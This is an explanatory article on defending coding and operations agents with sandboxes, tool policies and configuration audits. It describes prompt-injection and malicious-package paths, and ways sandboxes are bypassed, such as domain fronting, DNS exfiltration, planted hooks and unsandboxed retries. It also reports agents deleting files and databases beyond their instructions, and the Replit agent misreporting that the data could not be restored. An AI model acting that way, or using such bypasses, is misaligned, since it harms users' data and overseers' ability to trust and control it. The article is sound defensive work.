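# Sandboxes, tool policies and configuration audits for coding and operations agents

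## What agents can damage and how the three controls divide the work

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. A coding agent changes and runs code in a software project. An operations agent manages servers, deployments or accounts. Both run commands on real machines, where a wrong command can delete files, leak passwords or take a service down.

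Three kinds of control limit the damage. A tool policy specifies which tools an agent may call and is enforced outside the model. A sandbox enforces limits on the files, processes and network addresses that a running program and its child processes can reach. A configuration audit automatically checks settings, file permissions and network exposure for known mistakes. Software companies and open-source projects added these controls to agents mostly during 2025 and 2026, but the ideas behind them date from 1970s operating-system research.

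### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and ordinary software around it turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The "shell" tool, for example, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model then returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as one to run `cat README.md`, which prints a file. After a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message instead of a tool call. A single user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

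The model only generates a request to run a command. A conventional program then runs the command or rejects the request. But whatever a tool returns is added to the same conversation as the user's instructions, no matter who wrote it.

Operations agents often run unattended. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop used by OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025, and by similar systems. The software waits for an event, such as a chat message or a scheduled job. Messages arrive through a gateway, a long-running service that checks who may message the agent, holds credentials (keys, tokens or passwords that let their holder act on another system) and passes work to the agent. The software then adds stored memory and chat history to the request, and the loop runs much as it does in Codex, up to a maximum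 number of steps.

### One server, two agents

Suppose a small company has a single Linux server. An engineer works on it from an account named `dev`, whose home directory holds a project directory with the company's code, an SSH key that gives access to the company's other machines, and a token for its cloud account. The engineer installs a coding agent that fixes failing tests in the project, then an operations agent that restarts services when a colleague asks by chat, with a gateway on the same server to receive the messages. Both agents run as `dev` because the engineer installed them from that account, and `dev` has the right to restart services.

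Neither job requires the SSH key or the cloud token, but both agents can read them because of how Linux handles permissions. When one program starts another, the new process receives copies of its parent's user and group IDs, and the kernel (the core of the operating system) uses those IDs to decide which files the process may open, as the Linux manual's *credentials(7)* page explains. The agent software runs as `dev`, so the shell it starts, the test runner that the shell starts and any code inside the tests also run as `dev`. Some special programs switch to a different ID when they start, and the engineer could have created a separate account for each agent. Otherwise, the kernel applies the same check to a command from the model as to one that the engineer typed.

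Coding agents normally run command-line tools with the user's own permissions, as NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (2026) notes. *ParseGap* (2026) studied eight coding agents in production use and found that all of them passed approved command text to a system shell, which can start any program the account is allowed to run.

The damage can also extend beyond the server. Anyone who can read the SSH key can log in to the other machines, and the cloud token may be enough to delete a database hosted elsewhere. Moving these secrets from files to environment variables (named values that a program passes to the programs it starts) does not help much by itself. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent set up this way, where every shell command automatically has the credentials.

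### Four ways the harm begins

The first needs no attacker, because the model can make a mistake. Willison (2025) recorded a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which deletes the listed directories without confirmation. The first three targets look like routine tidying, but `~/` is the user's home directory, and the command removed most of the files on that person's Mac. On the example server, the same command would delete the project, the key and the token.

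Other mistakes are harder to see in the text of a command. SC Media UK, in *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, reported a case in September 2026. An agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere on the disk. It treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the developer's live files and deleted about 48,000 of them, damaging the project's version history beyond recovery. TechRadar, in *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, reported an allegation that the agent was Claude Code. A person watching the screen has little chance to step in when the deletion takes 103 seconds.

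Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents, and the examples it has published mostly concern systems beyond the developer's machine. In one, the model misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository. In others, it uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and attempted changes to a production database. Anthropic attributed all three to an overeager model taking initiative the user had not intended.

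Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. It works because of the shared conversation described above. According to NVIDIA, the usual carriers are repositories, pull requests (proposed code changes), version histories, files of standing instructions for agents, and responses from external tools. In the example, an outside contributor might claim in a test file comment that the test passes only after the contents of `~/.ssh` are sent to a certain web address. The coding agent reads the comment because its job is to investigate the failing test. Pirch and colleagues hold that current models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, and that no widely adopted fix exists.

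A malicious package or tool can cause damage even when the model does nothing wrong. For example, the model installs a library that the tests require, and the library's installation script runs as `dev` and copies the cloud token. Add-ons for the agent carry the same risk. OpenClaw users can install "skills", which are written instructions that may come bundled with programs. Pirch and colleagues cite a count by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal of hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. A malicious skill can also change the list of directories in which the system looks for programs, so that the agent calls the usual command and gets the attacker's version.

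Last, an outsider may reach the gateway and give the agent instructions. The documentation of Clawdbot, OpenClaw's earlier name, describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." Suppose the example gateway accepts connections from the whole internet when it should accept them only on loopback, the address a machine uses to connect to itself. If it also requires no password, a stranger can tell the operations agent to print the cloud token, and nothing in the request distinguishes it from a colleague's.

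### What each control decides

A tool policy determines which tools the agent can use. The operations agent on the example server does not need a shell, so the engineer could give it only one tool, which restarts services from a short list. A stranger who got through the gateway could then cause a nuisance by restarting the company's website at a bad moment, but could not print the token, because the agent has no tool that can read a file.

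A coding agent, by contrast, must run programs to run tests. Once a tool policy permits a shell, it can do little to restrict how the agent uses it. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* explains that the policy filters tools by name and does not inspect what happens inside a shell command. An agent that is denied the "write" and "edit" tools but allowed the shell is therefore not read-only, because shell commands can also write files.

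The coding agent therefore depends mainly on the sandbox, which limits what a tool can reach once it is running. A sensible sandbox here would let commands read and change the project directory, hide the rest of the home directory, and allow network connections only to the package registry. The command ending in `~/` would then be unable to reach the key or the token, but it could still wreck the project, which has to be inside the sandbox for the agent to be useful. NVIDIA recommends that the operating system enforce these limits. An agent's own software can check a command before it starts but can't monitor what happens once that command launches other programs, whereas the operating system's limits apply to every process in the sandbox.

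An agent's sandbox doesn't necessarily cover all of its tools. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool. MCP servers are separate programs that offer extra tools over a common protocol, and those tools have to supply their own protection.

Pirch and colleagues attacked OpenClaw and three similar agents, using recommended settings where they could. Five of their attacks tested sandboxing, including stealing stored credentials and overwriting the agent's own code. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. One succeeded against IronClaw, one against NemoClaw and none against Nanobot, whose optional sandbox the researchers had switched on. This was a small test of particular versions, but the large gap suggests that sandboxing matters. Two other attacks worked on all four agents: extracting another user's data and sending messages to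 people the agent had no reason to contact. Limiting which files a process can open does not restrict whom an agent can message.

The configuration audit checks whether the policy and the sandbox are in force and who can reach the gateway, but does not evaluate individual commands. An engineer might switch the sandbox off to debug a problem and forget to switch it back on, or change a network setting so that a colleague can connect from home. Over time, such changes cause drift, a gap between the protection an operator believes is active and the protection that is. OpenClaw's developers supply an audit command and advise running it regularly, especially after configuration changes. It reports, among other things, gateways with weak access checks and, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, configuration files that every account on the machine can read. Drift can also start with the model.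 Rapid7's *CVE-2026-45001* describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.20 through which a manipulated model with access to the gateway tool could change protected settings, including the sandbox policy.

### Limits on damage, not better judgement

The three controls only limit the damage from the model's bad choices; they don't make it choose better. Even inside a perfect sandbox, the coding agent can still put `~/` at the end of a delete command or be misled by the comment in the test file. Pirch and colleagues compare the model to an ordinary operating system user, whom anyone might deceive. The system has to stay secure whatever that user does.

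A stronger model may not remove the need for these controls. When the same researchers repeated their attacks on IronClaw with Gemini-2.5 and GPT-5.5, the models carried out most of them without objection, although some attacks needed rewording and one failed on GPT-5.5 within the available budget. Newer models may well do better. Even then, written instructions such as "never read SSH keys" are no substitute for a control, because only the model interprets them and later text in the conversation can override them.

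Some developers work on judgement directly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews each action before it runs, which is a separate line of defence and can miss things. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and five partner agencies released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. In the passage that the company TinyFish quotes, the agencies tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains."

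### Three principles from 1975

Little of this reasoning is new. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers, three of which apply directly to agents.

**Least privilege** means giving every program and user only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. For example, a coding agent that fixes tests should have access to the project directory but not the SSH key. Agents do not reliably follow this principle on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The principle is also hard to apply because the access an agent needs can change partway through a task. Permissions broad enough for every task are too broad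 for most of them, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that permissions that are too tight stop the agent from finishing its work.

**Fail-safe defaults** means denying access unless it is explicitly permitted. In present-day terms, this favours an allowlist, which permits only what it names, over a denylist, which permits everything except what it names. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this default because mistakes in an allowlist are easier to notice. If an engineer leaves the package site off an allowlist, the next installation fails and someone soon reports it, whereas a hostile site left off a denylist stays reachable and nobody notices because everything keeps working. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, observe that coding agents routinely start from the opposite default, inheriting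 the user's access to files, credentials and the network once installed.

**Complete mediation** means that the system checks every access to every object. Suppose the engineer adds a rule that stops the agent's file-reading tool from opening anything in `~/.ssh`. The shell tool can still print a private key stored there with `cat`, so the rule blocks only one of two ways to read the key. The principle also covers cached decisions. If the engineer approves a command on Monday and withdraws the approval on Tuesday, the system must not keep allowing the command based on Monday's approval.

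Saltzer and Schroeder offered these principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation indicates possible trouble and calls for a careful check of whether it matters. The example server violates least privilege by running two agents under one account. This might be tolerable if a sandbox hid the home directory from both agents, but nothing hides it in the engineer's initial setup.

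## 2025: from approval prompts to sandboxes enforced by the operating system

In early 2025, the main protection for the SSH key would have been the engineer, who approved the coding agent's commands one at a time. This meant reading each command and predicting what it would do, sometimes hundreds of times a day. During the year, developers handed part of this job to the operating system. Its kernel can refuse an action when a program attempts it, without anyone having to predict what the command will do.

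### Approving commands one at a time

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the older system of approval prompts in Claude Code. The agent starts out read-only, so it can look through the project without asking. It needs permission to edit a file or run a command, except for a few commands, such as `echo` and `cat`, that Anthropic considers safe.

Users can reduce the number of approval prompts by writing rules that allow a command, refuse it or ask about it. Lecture slides from UT Austin suggest starting with rules that allow `git status*`, `git diff*`, `ls*` and a few similar commands, refuse `sudo*` and `git push --force*`, and ask about other shell commands. The asterisk stands for whatever follows. The slides advise adding an allow rule only when a prompt has become annoying and the user can say why skipping it is safe.

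These rules match the text of a command, but the same command can be written in different ways. The rule against `git push --force*` matches `git push --force origin main`, which overwrites the shared history of a project, but not `git push origin main --force`, which does the same thing. Rules that allow commands can also fail. `git diff` normally only displays changes, but one of its options writes the output to a file, so a rule that allows `git diff*` as plain text also allows overwriting files. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's strictest approval mode runs known-safe read commands without asking, but asks before running Git commands with output options.

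Better patterns can fix mistakes like these, but they can't make it safe to approve `npm test`, a common command for running a JavaScript project's tests. The command runs whatever program the project's `package.json` file names, and the coding agent is allowed to edit that file. Once the engineer has approved `npm test`, the agent can use it to run any program, and so can an outsider whose comment has misled the agent. A rule checks only a command's text, but what the command does also depends on the state of the machine, which the agent keeps changing. That state includes the files the command reads, the variables it inherits and the replies it gets from servers.

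The approval check also doesn't cover the other programs that a command starts. NVIDIA describes indirection, in which an approved tool calls a restricted one, as a common way for attackers to get around allowlists. *Sandboxing*, from the makers of Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, similarly describes tool permissions as of limited use once an agent runs a complicated script.

### Approval by habit

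An approval prompt protects users only if they read it, even when the command it shows is easy to understand. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and an attentive user would accept most of them too, so this figure alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests they read some dialogues. But people can reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

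A controlled study gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

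This result should be discounted somewhat because the testers worked in a prepared environment and had no files of their own to lose. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start, in which case fatigue doesn't explain the whole drop. Anthropic also published the study to justify letting a model handle approvals by default. Still, only a very large correction would turn 13.6% into a dependable safeguard.

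Many users had loosened the approval prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node. An interpreter rule is nearly as broad as allowing any command, because an interpreter runs whatever code it is given. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

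### An instruction that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts both the coding tools and the finished program. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, and incorrectly told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin posted the exchanges on X.

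The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so no software outside the model stopped the agent from using its working access to the production database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases, along with a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Both measures limit what the agent can do, however the model interprets its instructions. For example, if the agent holds a credential only for the development database, customers' records survive even if it misreads an instruction.

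Lemkin's database was on another system that the agent was supposed to reach, so a sandbox on the developer's machine would have saved the data only if it had blocked connections to that system.

### The guarantee a sandbox gives

Operating-system sandboxes start from the running process instead of the command's text. The guarantee can be put in terms of three sets: W, the files and directories a command may write; R, further files that it may only read; and A, the network hosts it may contact. Take a command that the agent starts, together with every process descended from it. Then:

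- if any of these processes writes to a file, the file is in W;
- if any of them reads a file, the file is in W or R;
- if any of them connects to a host, the host is in A.

None of these conditions depends on the command's wording. The engineer no longer has to work out what `npm test` will start, because the same three limits apply to whatever it starts.

How much this protects depends entirely on what is in the sets. If R contains the whole disk, the second condition rules out nothing.

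### How macOS and Linux enforce it

macOS includes a sandboxing mechanism called Seatbelt. The agent software runs each command through `sandbox-exec` with a profile that lists which operations to permit or refuse. A suitable profile refuses everything by default, then permits reading files, and permits writing only inside the project directory. The kernel applies the profile to the command and any processes it starts. OpenAI's Codex uses a profile that matches the sandbox mode the user selected.

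Linux has no single equivalent, so agents combine several kernel features.

**Namespaces** give a process its own view of some part of the system. In a new mount namespace, a process sees a different arrangement of files than processes outside it do. In a new network namespace, it has no connection to the outside unless someone provides one. A user namespace lets an ordinary account such as `dev` create the other kinds without administrator rights.

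**Bubblewrap** (`bwrap`) is a small program that uses namespaces to build the sandbox. It starts with an empty file tree and adds directories from the real machine, each either read-only or writable. Mounting the whole disk read-only and then the project on top as writable lets the sandboxed command see every file but change only the project. Any directory that `bwrap` leaves out appears not to exist.

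*Sandboxing AI agents in Linux* includes a working script of this sort that runs Claude Code itself inside bubblewrap. It mounts 28 files and directories read-only, including the system's programs and libraries, and three others writable: the current project, a cache and Claude Code's data directory. It does not mount `~/.ssh`, so the key is absent from the sandbox. The script's author built the list by running the agent, seeing what broke and adding what was missing.

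**Landlock**, available since Linux 5.13, restricts file access without rearranging the directory tree. A process gives the kernel a list of directories and the rights to keep in each, after which neither it nor its children can regain the other rights. According to OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, Codex keeps Landlock as a backup for systems where bubblewrap is unavailable. The code sets enforcement to "best effort", so an older kernel applies whichever restrictions it supports. Commands still run on such a machine, possibly with less protection than the user assumes.

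**Seccomp** filters system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel to open a file, start a process or send data. It can refuse a whole type of call, but it can't follow a pointer to the file name inside one, so it suits rules such as "no new sockets of this kind" better than rules about directories. Claude Code uses an optional seccomp filter to block Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. A sandboxed program could use such a socket to get a program outside the sandbox to do what it can't do itself. For example, anyone who can send commands to Docker's control socket can start a container with the host's whole disk attached.

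Codex sets a flag called `no_new_privs` before it installs the seccomp filter. Some Linux programs, such as `sudo`, switch to a more powerful user ID when they start. The flag prevents that switch for the process and everything it launches, and nothing can unset it.

Setting up the sandbox can conflict with the machine's other defences. Ubuntu 24.04 and later stop bubblewrap from creating user namespaces by default. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives a short security profile that lifts the restriction only for `bwrap`, while OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts it for every program on the machine. The profile is the better fix for the example server because it follows the principle of least privilege.

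### The proxy outside the sandbox

File rules can be set in advance, but a network allowlist contains hostnames such as `registry.npmjs.org`, while the kernel uses numeric addresses that change. Claude Code therefore sends traffic through a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. The sandboxed command can reach the internet only through a socket leading to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, where the command cannot alter it. The proxy connects if the requested hostname is on the allowlist. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user.

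The proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it relies on the hostname that the command supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this through domain fronting, where a program gives an allowed hostname in the visible part of a connection and requests a different site on the same large hosting service in the encrypted part. An attacker may not need domain fronting if the allowlist includes `github.com`, because a malicious script can upload files to the attacker's own GitHub account. Organisations that need stricter control can supply a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

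Codex can also filter by hostname, but only if the user turns on network access and separately enables the filter. The filter blocks loopback and private addresses unless the user makes an exception. On the example server, this can protect the operations agent's gateway, which may be listening on loopback. An attacker who controls an allowed domain could try to point it at a local address after Codex has checked the domain. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

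### One package installation, step by step

Suppose the engineer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox and allowed access to the package registry, and the agent runs `npm install` to add a library that the tests require. The library contains a malicious installation script that attempts four things.

It first writes files into the project directory. This succeeds because the project is in W, as it must be for a package manager to work. The malicious code is now part of the project and will run again whenever a test loads the library.

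Next the script reads the SSH key in `~/.ssh`, also successfully. By default, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands read nearly the entire computer, and Anthropic states that this includes `~/.ssh/` and `~/.aws/credentials`. The script could also read the key in Codex's default mode. A change note in the Codex source code, mirrored at git.halfakop.ru, describes both the read-only and the workspace-write modes as "full-read".

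The third attempt is to add a line to `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that the shell runs each time the engineer opens a terminal. The default write rule blocks this in both agents because the file is outside the project.

Last, the script tries to send the key to an unfamiliar server. Codex blocks the connection because its commands have no network access by default. Claude Code's allowlist contains only domains someone has approved, so it asks the engineer about this one. If the engineer says no, the key stays on the machine.

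The defaults therefore stop two of the four actions, and only the network rule protects the key. The key can still leak, because the script can print it and the script's output goes into the model's conversation. *Codex CLI Filesystem Security* (2026) traces this path from a credential file to the conversation, and then to a later tool call or reply. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its web-fetching tool and any tools from MCP servers run outside the sandbox, under permission rules, and could send the key out in a request that looks unrelated.

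Both agents let users restrict which files can be read. In Claude Code, two settings deny reads of the home directory and then re-allow the project. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* limits Codex to reading the project and the minimal system files that developer tools need, and denies it any file ending in `.env`, where projects often keep secrets. Neither company says on these pages why reads are open by default, but a likely reason is compatibility, because compilers, package managers and language runtimes read settings from all over the disk, as the 28 mounts in the bubblewrap script suggest.

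The installation can also fail for innocent reasons, such as when `npm` tries to write outside the project. Claude Code may then propose rerunning the command outside the sandbox. The engineer sees a request to run `npm install`, the sort of prompt people approve without thinking. If the engineer approves, none of the sandbox's limits applies and all four of the script's actions succeed. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false turns off these retries.

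### Why file and network limits need each other

If the sandbox in that example restricted files but left the network open, the script would read the key and send it out immediately. The default macOS profile described in Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* has this weakness because it confines writes to the project but permits broad reads and network access. It would have kept the `~/` deletion described earlier from affecting anything outside the project, but it does not prevent a script from stealing the key.

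Now suppose the sandbox restricts the network but allows writes anywhere. The script can't send the key, so it adds a command to `~/.bashrc` to send it later. When the engineer opens a new terminal, the shell runs that command outside any sandbox and sends the key over an ordinary connection. NVIDIA gives other variants. A changed address in `~/.gitconfig` can redirect data to an attacker, and a tampered copy of `python` in `~/.local/bin` can run the next time someone uses Python.

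Anthropic made this argument when it launched the sandbox, and added that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys". Because the sandbox allows file reads by default, only its network restrictions protect the keys from theft. Approving a broad domain or excluding a command from the sandbox weakens that protection, although neither setting refers to files.

Even with both limits in place, malicious code can escape the sandbox through the project directory. Zed points out that programs outside the sandbox later run code from that directory. Git can run programs that a repository defines, some editors' language servers execute project code to analyse it, and a shell prompt that displays Git status may run Git every time it appears. Codex reduces this risk by keeping the project's `.git` directory read-only, along with two directories that hold agent configuration. But when the engineer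 runs the tests in a normal terminal, as usual, the malicious library would still run with full access.

### What three agents do by default

The table lists the defaults that the three companies documented in mid-2026. All rows after the first describe behavior with the sandbox on, and the Gemini CLI entries for files and network refer to its default macOS profile.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
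|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until the user enables it | On | Off until the user enables it |
| Writes | Working directory | Workspace and `/tmp`, except `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` | Project directory |
| Reads | Nearly the whole machine | Whole machine | Broad |
| Network | Asks about each new domain | Off | Open |
| When a command needs more | May retry outside the sandbox, with approval | Asks for approval | Asks to add permissions for that run |

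The first row probably matters most. According to the October 2025 version of *Sandbox & approvals* (2025), part of the Codex documentation, Codex already worked automatically inside the project directory and required approval for anything outside it or on the network. A new Codex user therefore has a sandbox by default, while a new Claude Code user has to run `/sandbox` and, on Linux, install bubblewrap and a relay program. In Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, the setting for the whole-program sandbox has no default value, and the setting for sandboxing individual tools defaults to false.

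The agents also differ in what they do when the sandbox can't start. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs commands without a sandbox, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start instead. Codex looks for a bundled helper and warns the user if the helper can't work either.

Gemini CLI does best in the last row, because approval adds particular directories or network access for a single run and leaves the other limits in place. However, it is now less important. *An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026) announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving individual users on 18 June 2026 and that a new program, Antigravity CLI, would replace it for them. Enterprises and holders of paid keys would keep access.

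Antigravity CLI has four permission modes, one of which runs commands in a sandbox without asking, according to Journal du Net's *TEST. Antigravity CLI peut-il remplacer Claude Code ?*. The terminal sandbox in the related Antigravity editor was off by default when Google first added it, according to DeepakNess's *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*, though that may have changed. An Antigravity CLI release on 5 October 2026 removed the need for administrator rights to use the sandbox on Windows, according to Mynavi News' *Google「Antigravity CLI」、Windowsのサンドボックスを管理者権限なしで利用可能に* (2026). Zed turned its agent's sandbox on for all users from version 1.14.

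### Fewer prompts are not a measure of safety

Anthropic reported in its October 2025 launch post that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic did not say how many people or sessions the figure covers, or how their work compares with anyone else's.

The 84% figure measures the reduction in interruptions. It doesn't show how many of the eliminated prompts would have concerned a dangerous command, or how many attacks the sandbox would have stopped. Skipping all permission checks would reduce prompts by close to 100% and make the user less safe. The case for the sandbox's safety rests on the kernel's enforcement, and the figure shows only that people can have that enforcement with fewer interruptions.

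Fewer prompts may help indirectly, because people might read 16 more carefully than 100. The decline from 17% to 5% in the tester study fits that idea, but nobody in these sources tested it. The remaining prompts are also the important ones, such as requests to contact an unknown host or leave the sandbox.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring, and tasks can fail when the restrictions are too tight.

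### Containers and virtual machines

All the mechanisms described so far rely on the machine's own kernel to confine the command. So do containers, the packaged environments that tools such as Docker create. A container uses namespaces to get its own file tree, processes and network settings, but the programs inside still make their system calls to the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. The developer who wrote the bubblewrap script says that neither bubblewrap nor Docker is hardened isolation, and accepts the risk of an unknown kernel flaw.

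A virtual machine runs a separate kernel on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the layer that separates the virtual machine from the host. MicroVMs are stripped-down virtual machines that start quickly, and Docker sells agent sandboxes built on them. The separate kernel removes the most direct path to the host, but hypervisors have flaws too, so Docker's claim that there is "no path back to the host" is too strong. gVisor, an option in Gemini CLI on Linux, falls between containers and virtual machines. It runs a substitute kernel as an ordinary program between the container and the real kernel, so the real kernel handles far fewer requests from untrusted code.

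For the accidents and thefts in the running example, the choice of kernel matters less than what the engineer connects to the sandbox. An agent in a microVM could delete the engineer's whole home directory if it were attached as writable, while an agent in a plain container with only the project attached could not. The container also hides the SSH key by default, unlike the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex. Either way, the network needs its own rules. Docker's *Policies* describes a default that blocks outgoing web traffic unless a rule permits it, but the standard "Balanced" allowlist includes code hosts and common cloud services, so it still allows the upload to an attacker's account described above.

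Running one sandbox inside another causes problems. The Codex sandbox may not start inside a Docker container, because the container can block kernel features the sandbox needs. In that case, OpenAI advises relying on the container for isolation and running Codex inside it with full access, but warns that a malicious project could steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. Users who run Gemini CLI in a container and want a further sandbox have to share Docker's control socket with that container, which gives the agent software access to the socket. Anthropic warns that such access is effectively access to the host.

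### NVIDIA's guidance of January 2026

In January 2026, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, published a list of controls for coding agents. The team considers three mandatory: the sandbox must block network connections except to known-good destinations, writes outside the workspace, and writes to agent configuration files wherever they are.

The last of these goes beyond the general file rule because much of the configuration lies inside the workspace. A project can contain hooks, which are commands that the agent software runs automatically at set points, and settings that start MCP servers. Hooks and MCP servers often run outside the sandbox, so a malicious script that can edit these files can escape without a kernel flaw by adding a hook that later runs outside it. If the engineer commits the file, the hook may also reach every colleague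 who copies the repository. NVIDIA therefore wants users to make any changes to such files by hand, with no option to approve an agent's edit.

Claude Code's sandbox protects its `settings.json` files, and Codex's protects the `.codex` and `.agents` directories. NVIDIA's definition also includes instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md`, which Anthropic does not list among the protected files. The bubblewrap script does not meet NVIDIA's standard because it mounts Claude Code's data directory as writable. A hook planted there would run the next time the engineer started Claude Code without the script.

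Six further controls are recommended but not required:

- blocking reads outside the workspace;
- sandboxing the whole editor and everything it starts, including hooks and MCP servers;
- giving the sandbox its own kernel through virtualisation;
- asking the user again each time an action would break the isolation rules;
- supplying secrets only where a task needs them, instead of leaving them in the agent's environment;
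- clearing out the sandbox regularly, so that old code and secrets don't pile up.

The built-in sandboxes meet few of these by default. They leave file reads open and share the host's kernel, and commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit their parent process's environment variables, including any credentials. When a user approves a new host, Claude Code adds it to the allowlist for later commands. NVIDIA rejects this "allow-once / run-many" pattern because an address approved for one purpose stays open for any other.

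NVIDIA also recommends restricting DNS, the service that turns hostnames into numeric addresses. A program barred from connecting to an attacker's server may still be able to look up the server's name. If it looks up a name that contains part of the SSH key, the attacker's DNS server receives that part in the query.

To keep the rules workable, NVIDIA suggests applying them in four tiers. First, the organisation denies access to sensitive files, and no user can override this. Second, the agent can use the workspace freely, except for configuration files. Third, specific exceptions are allowed, such as reading one SSH key that a task requires. Fourth, everything else is refused unless the user approves it case by case. Claude Code supports this only in part. Administrators can fix the list of readable paths and allowed domains, but a developer can always add to the list of commands that run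 outside the sandbox.

The red team bases its ranking on experience and gives no measurements of how much each control contributes. The package installation suggests a reason to be stricter than NVIDIA, which makes blocking reads optional. That is reasonable as long as the network rule holds, but an engineer who doesn't need the SSH key for a coding task gains nothing by leaving it readable.

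## Winter 2025–26: tool policies for agents that run all the time

OpenClaw runs with nobody at the terminal to answer approval prompts, whereas coding agents in 2025 usually worked with an engineer present. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published it on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. It began as a link between WhatsApp and a coding agent, according to Thoughtworks' *So, you want to run OpenClaw?*. By early January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, and OpenClaw three days later.

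People run OpenClaw on their own machines. Its gateway connects chat services such as WhatsApp, Slack and Discord to an agent that can run shell commands, read and write files, and operate a web browser. The agent can also act on a schedule, for example by checking an inbox every morning, as TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw* describes. On the example server, a colleague might write "the website is down" in a chat, and the operations agent would restart the service while the engineer slept.

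### Why the limits have to come first

Approval prompts work poorly in this arrangement. If the agent asks the engineer, the website stays down until morning. If it asks the colleague, the decision goes to someone who wants the work done and may not know what the command does. When the agent runs as a scheduled job, there may be nobody to ask.

The agent also reads text that outsiders wrote. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, applies Willison's "lethal trifecta", the idea that an agent combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to communicate externally is likely to leak that data. An email account provides all three because strangers can write to it, it holds private messages and it can send new ones. Thoughtworks adds that no sandbox removes this trade-off. The owner still has to decide what the agent may access and accept the risk of losing it.

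Whoever runs the gateway therefore has to decide beforehand what the agent can do. By 10 January 2026, OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, had three settings for this. The sandbox setting determines where tools run, and the tool policy determines which tools the agent can call. "Elevated" mode lets shell commands run on the host despite the sandbox.

### Where tools run

The gateway itself always stays on the host. When sandboxing is on, the gateway sends shell commands, file edits and similar tool calls to a separate environment, by default a Docker container. The mode setting has three values:

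- `off` runs tools on the host, and is the default;
- `non-main` sandboxes every session except the agent's main one;
- `all` sandboxes every session.

A session is a conversation with its own history. Each group chat or channel has a separate session, so `non-main` mode runs requests from a group in a container and leaves the main session on the host. This protects the host from other people in the chat, but not from everything the agent reads. If the engineer uses the main session to summarize a web page that contains a prompt injection, any shell command the injection triggers runs on the host. The `all` mode prevents this by running the main session in a container too.

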